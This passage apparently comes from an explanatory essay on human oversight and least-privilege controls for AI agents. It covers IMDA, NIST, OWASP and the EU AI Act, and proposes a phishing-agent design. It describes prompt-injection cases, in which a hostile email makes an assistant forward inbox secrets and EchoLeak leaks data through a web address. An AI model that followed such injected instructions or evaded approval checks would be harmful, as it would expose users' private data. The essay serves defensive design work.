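IMDA's January version recommends approval checkpoints before high-stakes actions and irreversible ones, such as permanent deletions, messages and payments, and for unusual behaviour, including when an agent opens a database outside its normal work. Reviewing unusual reads this way is practical because it should produce few requests. The May version adds that organisations should monitor how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. Organisations could use those figures to spot careless approvals, but can't read *q* directly from them, because a low override rate may just mean that the agent made few mistakes.

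The May version includes a case study of Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user's confirmation, with regular audits of a sample |
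| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Investigate freely and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

For the middle group, the agent has high autonomy over information and low autonomy over action. The first group may be riskier than Dayos suggests. The company classes access requests as fully reversible, but a person given access by mistake may read confidential files before an administrator withdraws it.

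NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. One question is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Another is how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether its user has the right to see the result. The salary agent has this second problem, which a rule that only separates reading from writing wouldn't solve.

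Booth and colleagues also want to track where an agent's inputs came from to inform decisions about its actions, much as information-flow labels do. One of their possible test cases is an agent that analyses security information and either recommends or takes action, which describes the phishing agent well. They consider the risk higher than for ordinary office agents because security data is sensitive, so the extra risk here comes from what the agent reads.

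The project excludes systems that only retrieve documents to help a model answer a question, although these can also expose private data. It would probably include an agent that keeps searching as it works, even if the agent never changed anything, because taking action is optional in the definition Booth and colleagues use.

According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In November 2026, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments. It had a summary of the responses but no mention of a finished practice guide.

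OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* identifies three causes of damaging actions. An agent has excessive functionality if its tools can do more than the task needs, excessive permissions if its login allows more than the task needs, and excessive autonomy if nobody has to approve its high-impact actions.

In OWASP's main example, an assistant summarises a user's incoming email, but its mail tool can also send messages. A hostile email makes it search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. OWASP offers a remedy for each cause:

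- For excessive functionality, the developer can use a tool that only reads mail.
- For excessive permissions, the assistant can log in with read-only access.
- For excessive autonomy, the user can review each message and press "send".

All three remedies restrict sending but let the assistant read the whole inbox. They would stop this attack, but EchoLeak showed that an assistant can also leak private data through a web address in its answer.

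OWASP also recommends restricting what an agent may read, but it reserves human approval for high-impact actions. For example, an agent that recommends products should be able to read only the products table. Restricting access without requiring approval is sensible for most reading, although the payroll example shows that some searches may need approval too.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third place in OWASP's 2026 list of risks. The ranking partly reflects the opinions of practitioners, who thought the threat had grown considerably.

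Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the only law among these four texts, and it covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when a system provides information or recommendations for a human decision, so a high-risk system that only gives advice still needs oversight.

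### Dividing the phishing job

Attackers can make the cost calculation less reliable by changing *p*. If someone writes messages designed to make the phishing agent quarantine genuine invoices, the error rate for those invoices might rise from 2% to 50%. Reviewing a quarantine would then prevent an average loss of 1.75, up from 0.07 and well above the cost of a review.

A company could divide the job between the two phishing agents. The confined agent would quarantine reported messages without approval, using a tool that works only on the message it is examining. The searching agent would look for related messages in ordinary mailboxes and treat anything it received from the confined agent as untrusted. It would propose removals grouped by suspected attack, so that an administrator could examine the evidence without answering hundreds of separate requests. It could search the payroll mailbox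 only after an administrator approved that specific search.

Permanent deletion would still need approval. The company could occasionally add a harmless message to the list of proposed deletions, use software to prevent its deletion, and record whether the administrator noticed it. With the figures above, requiring approval would cost more than it saved if the administrator caught fewer than half of these planted errors.
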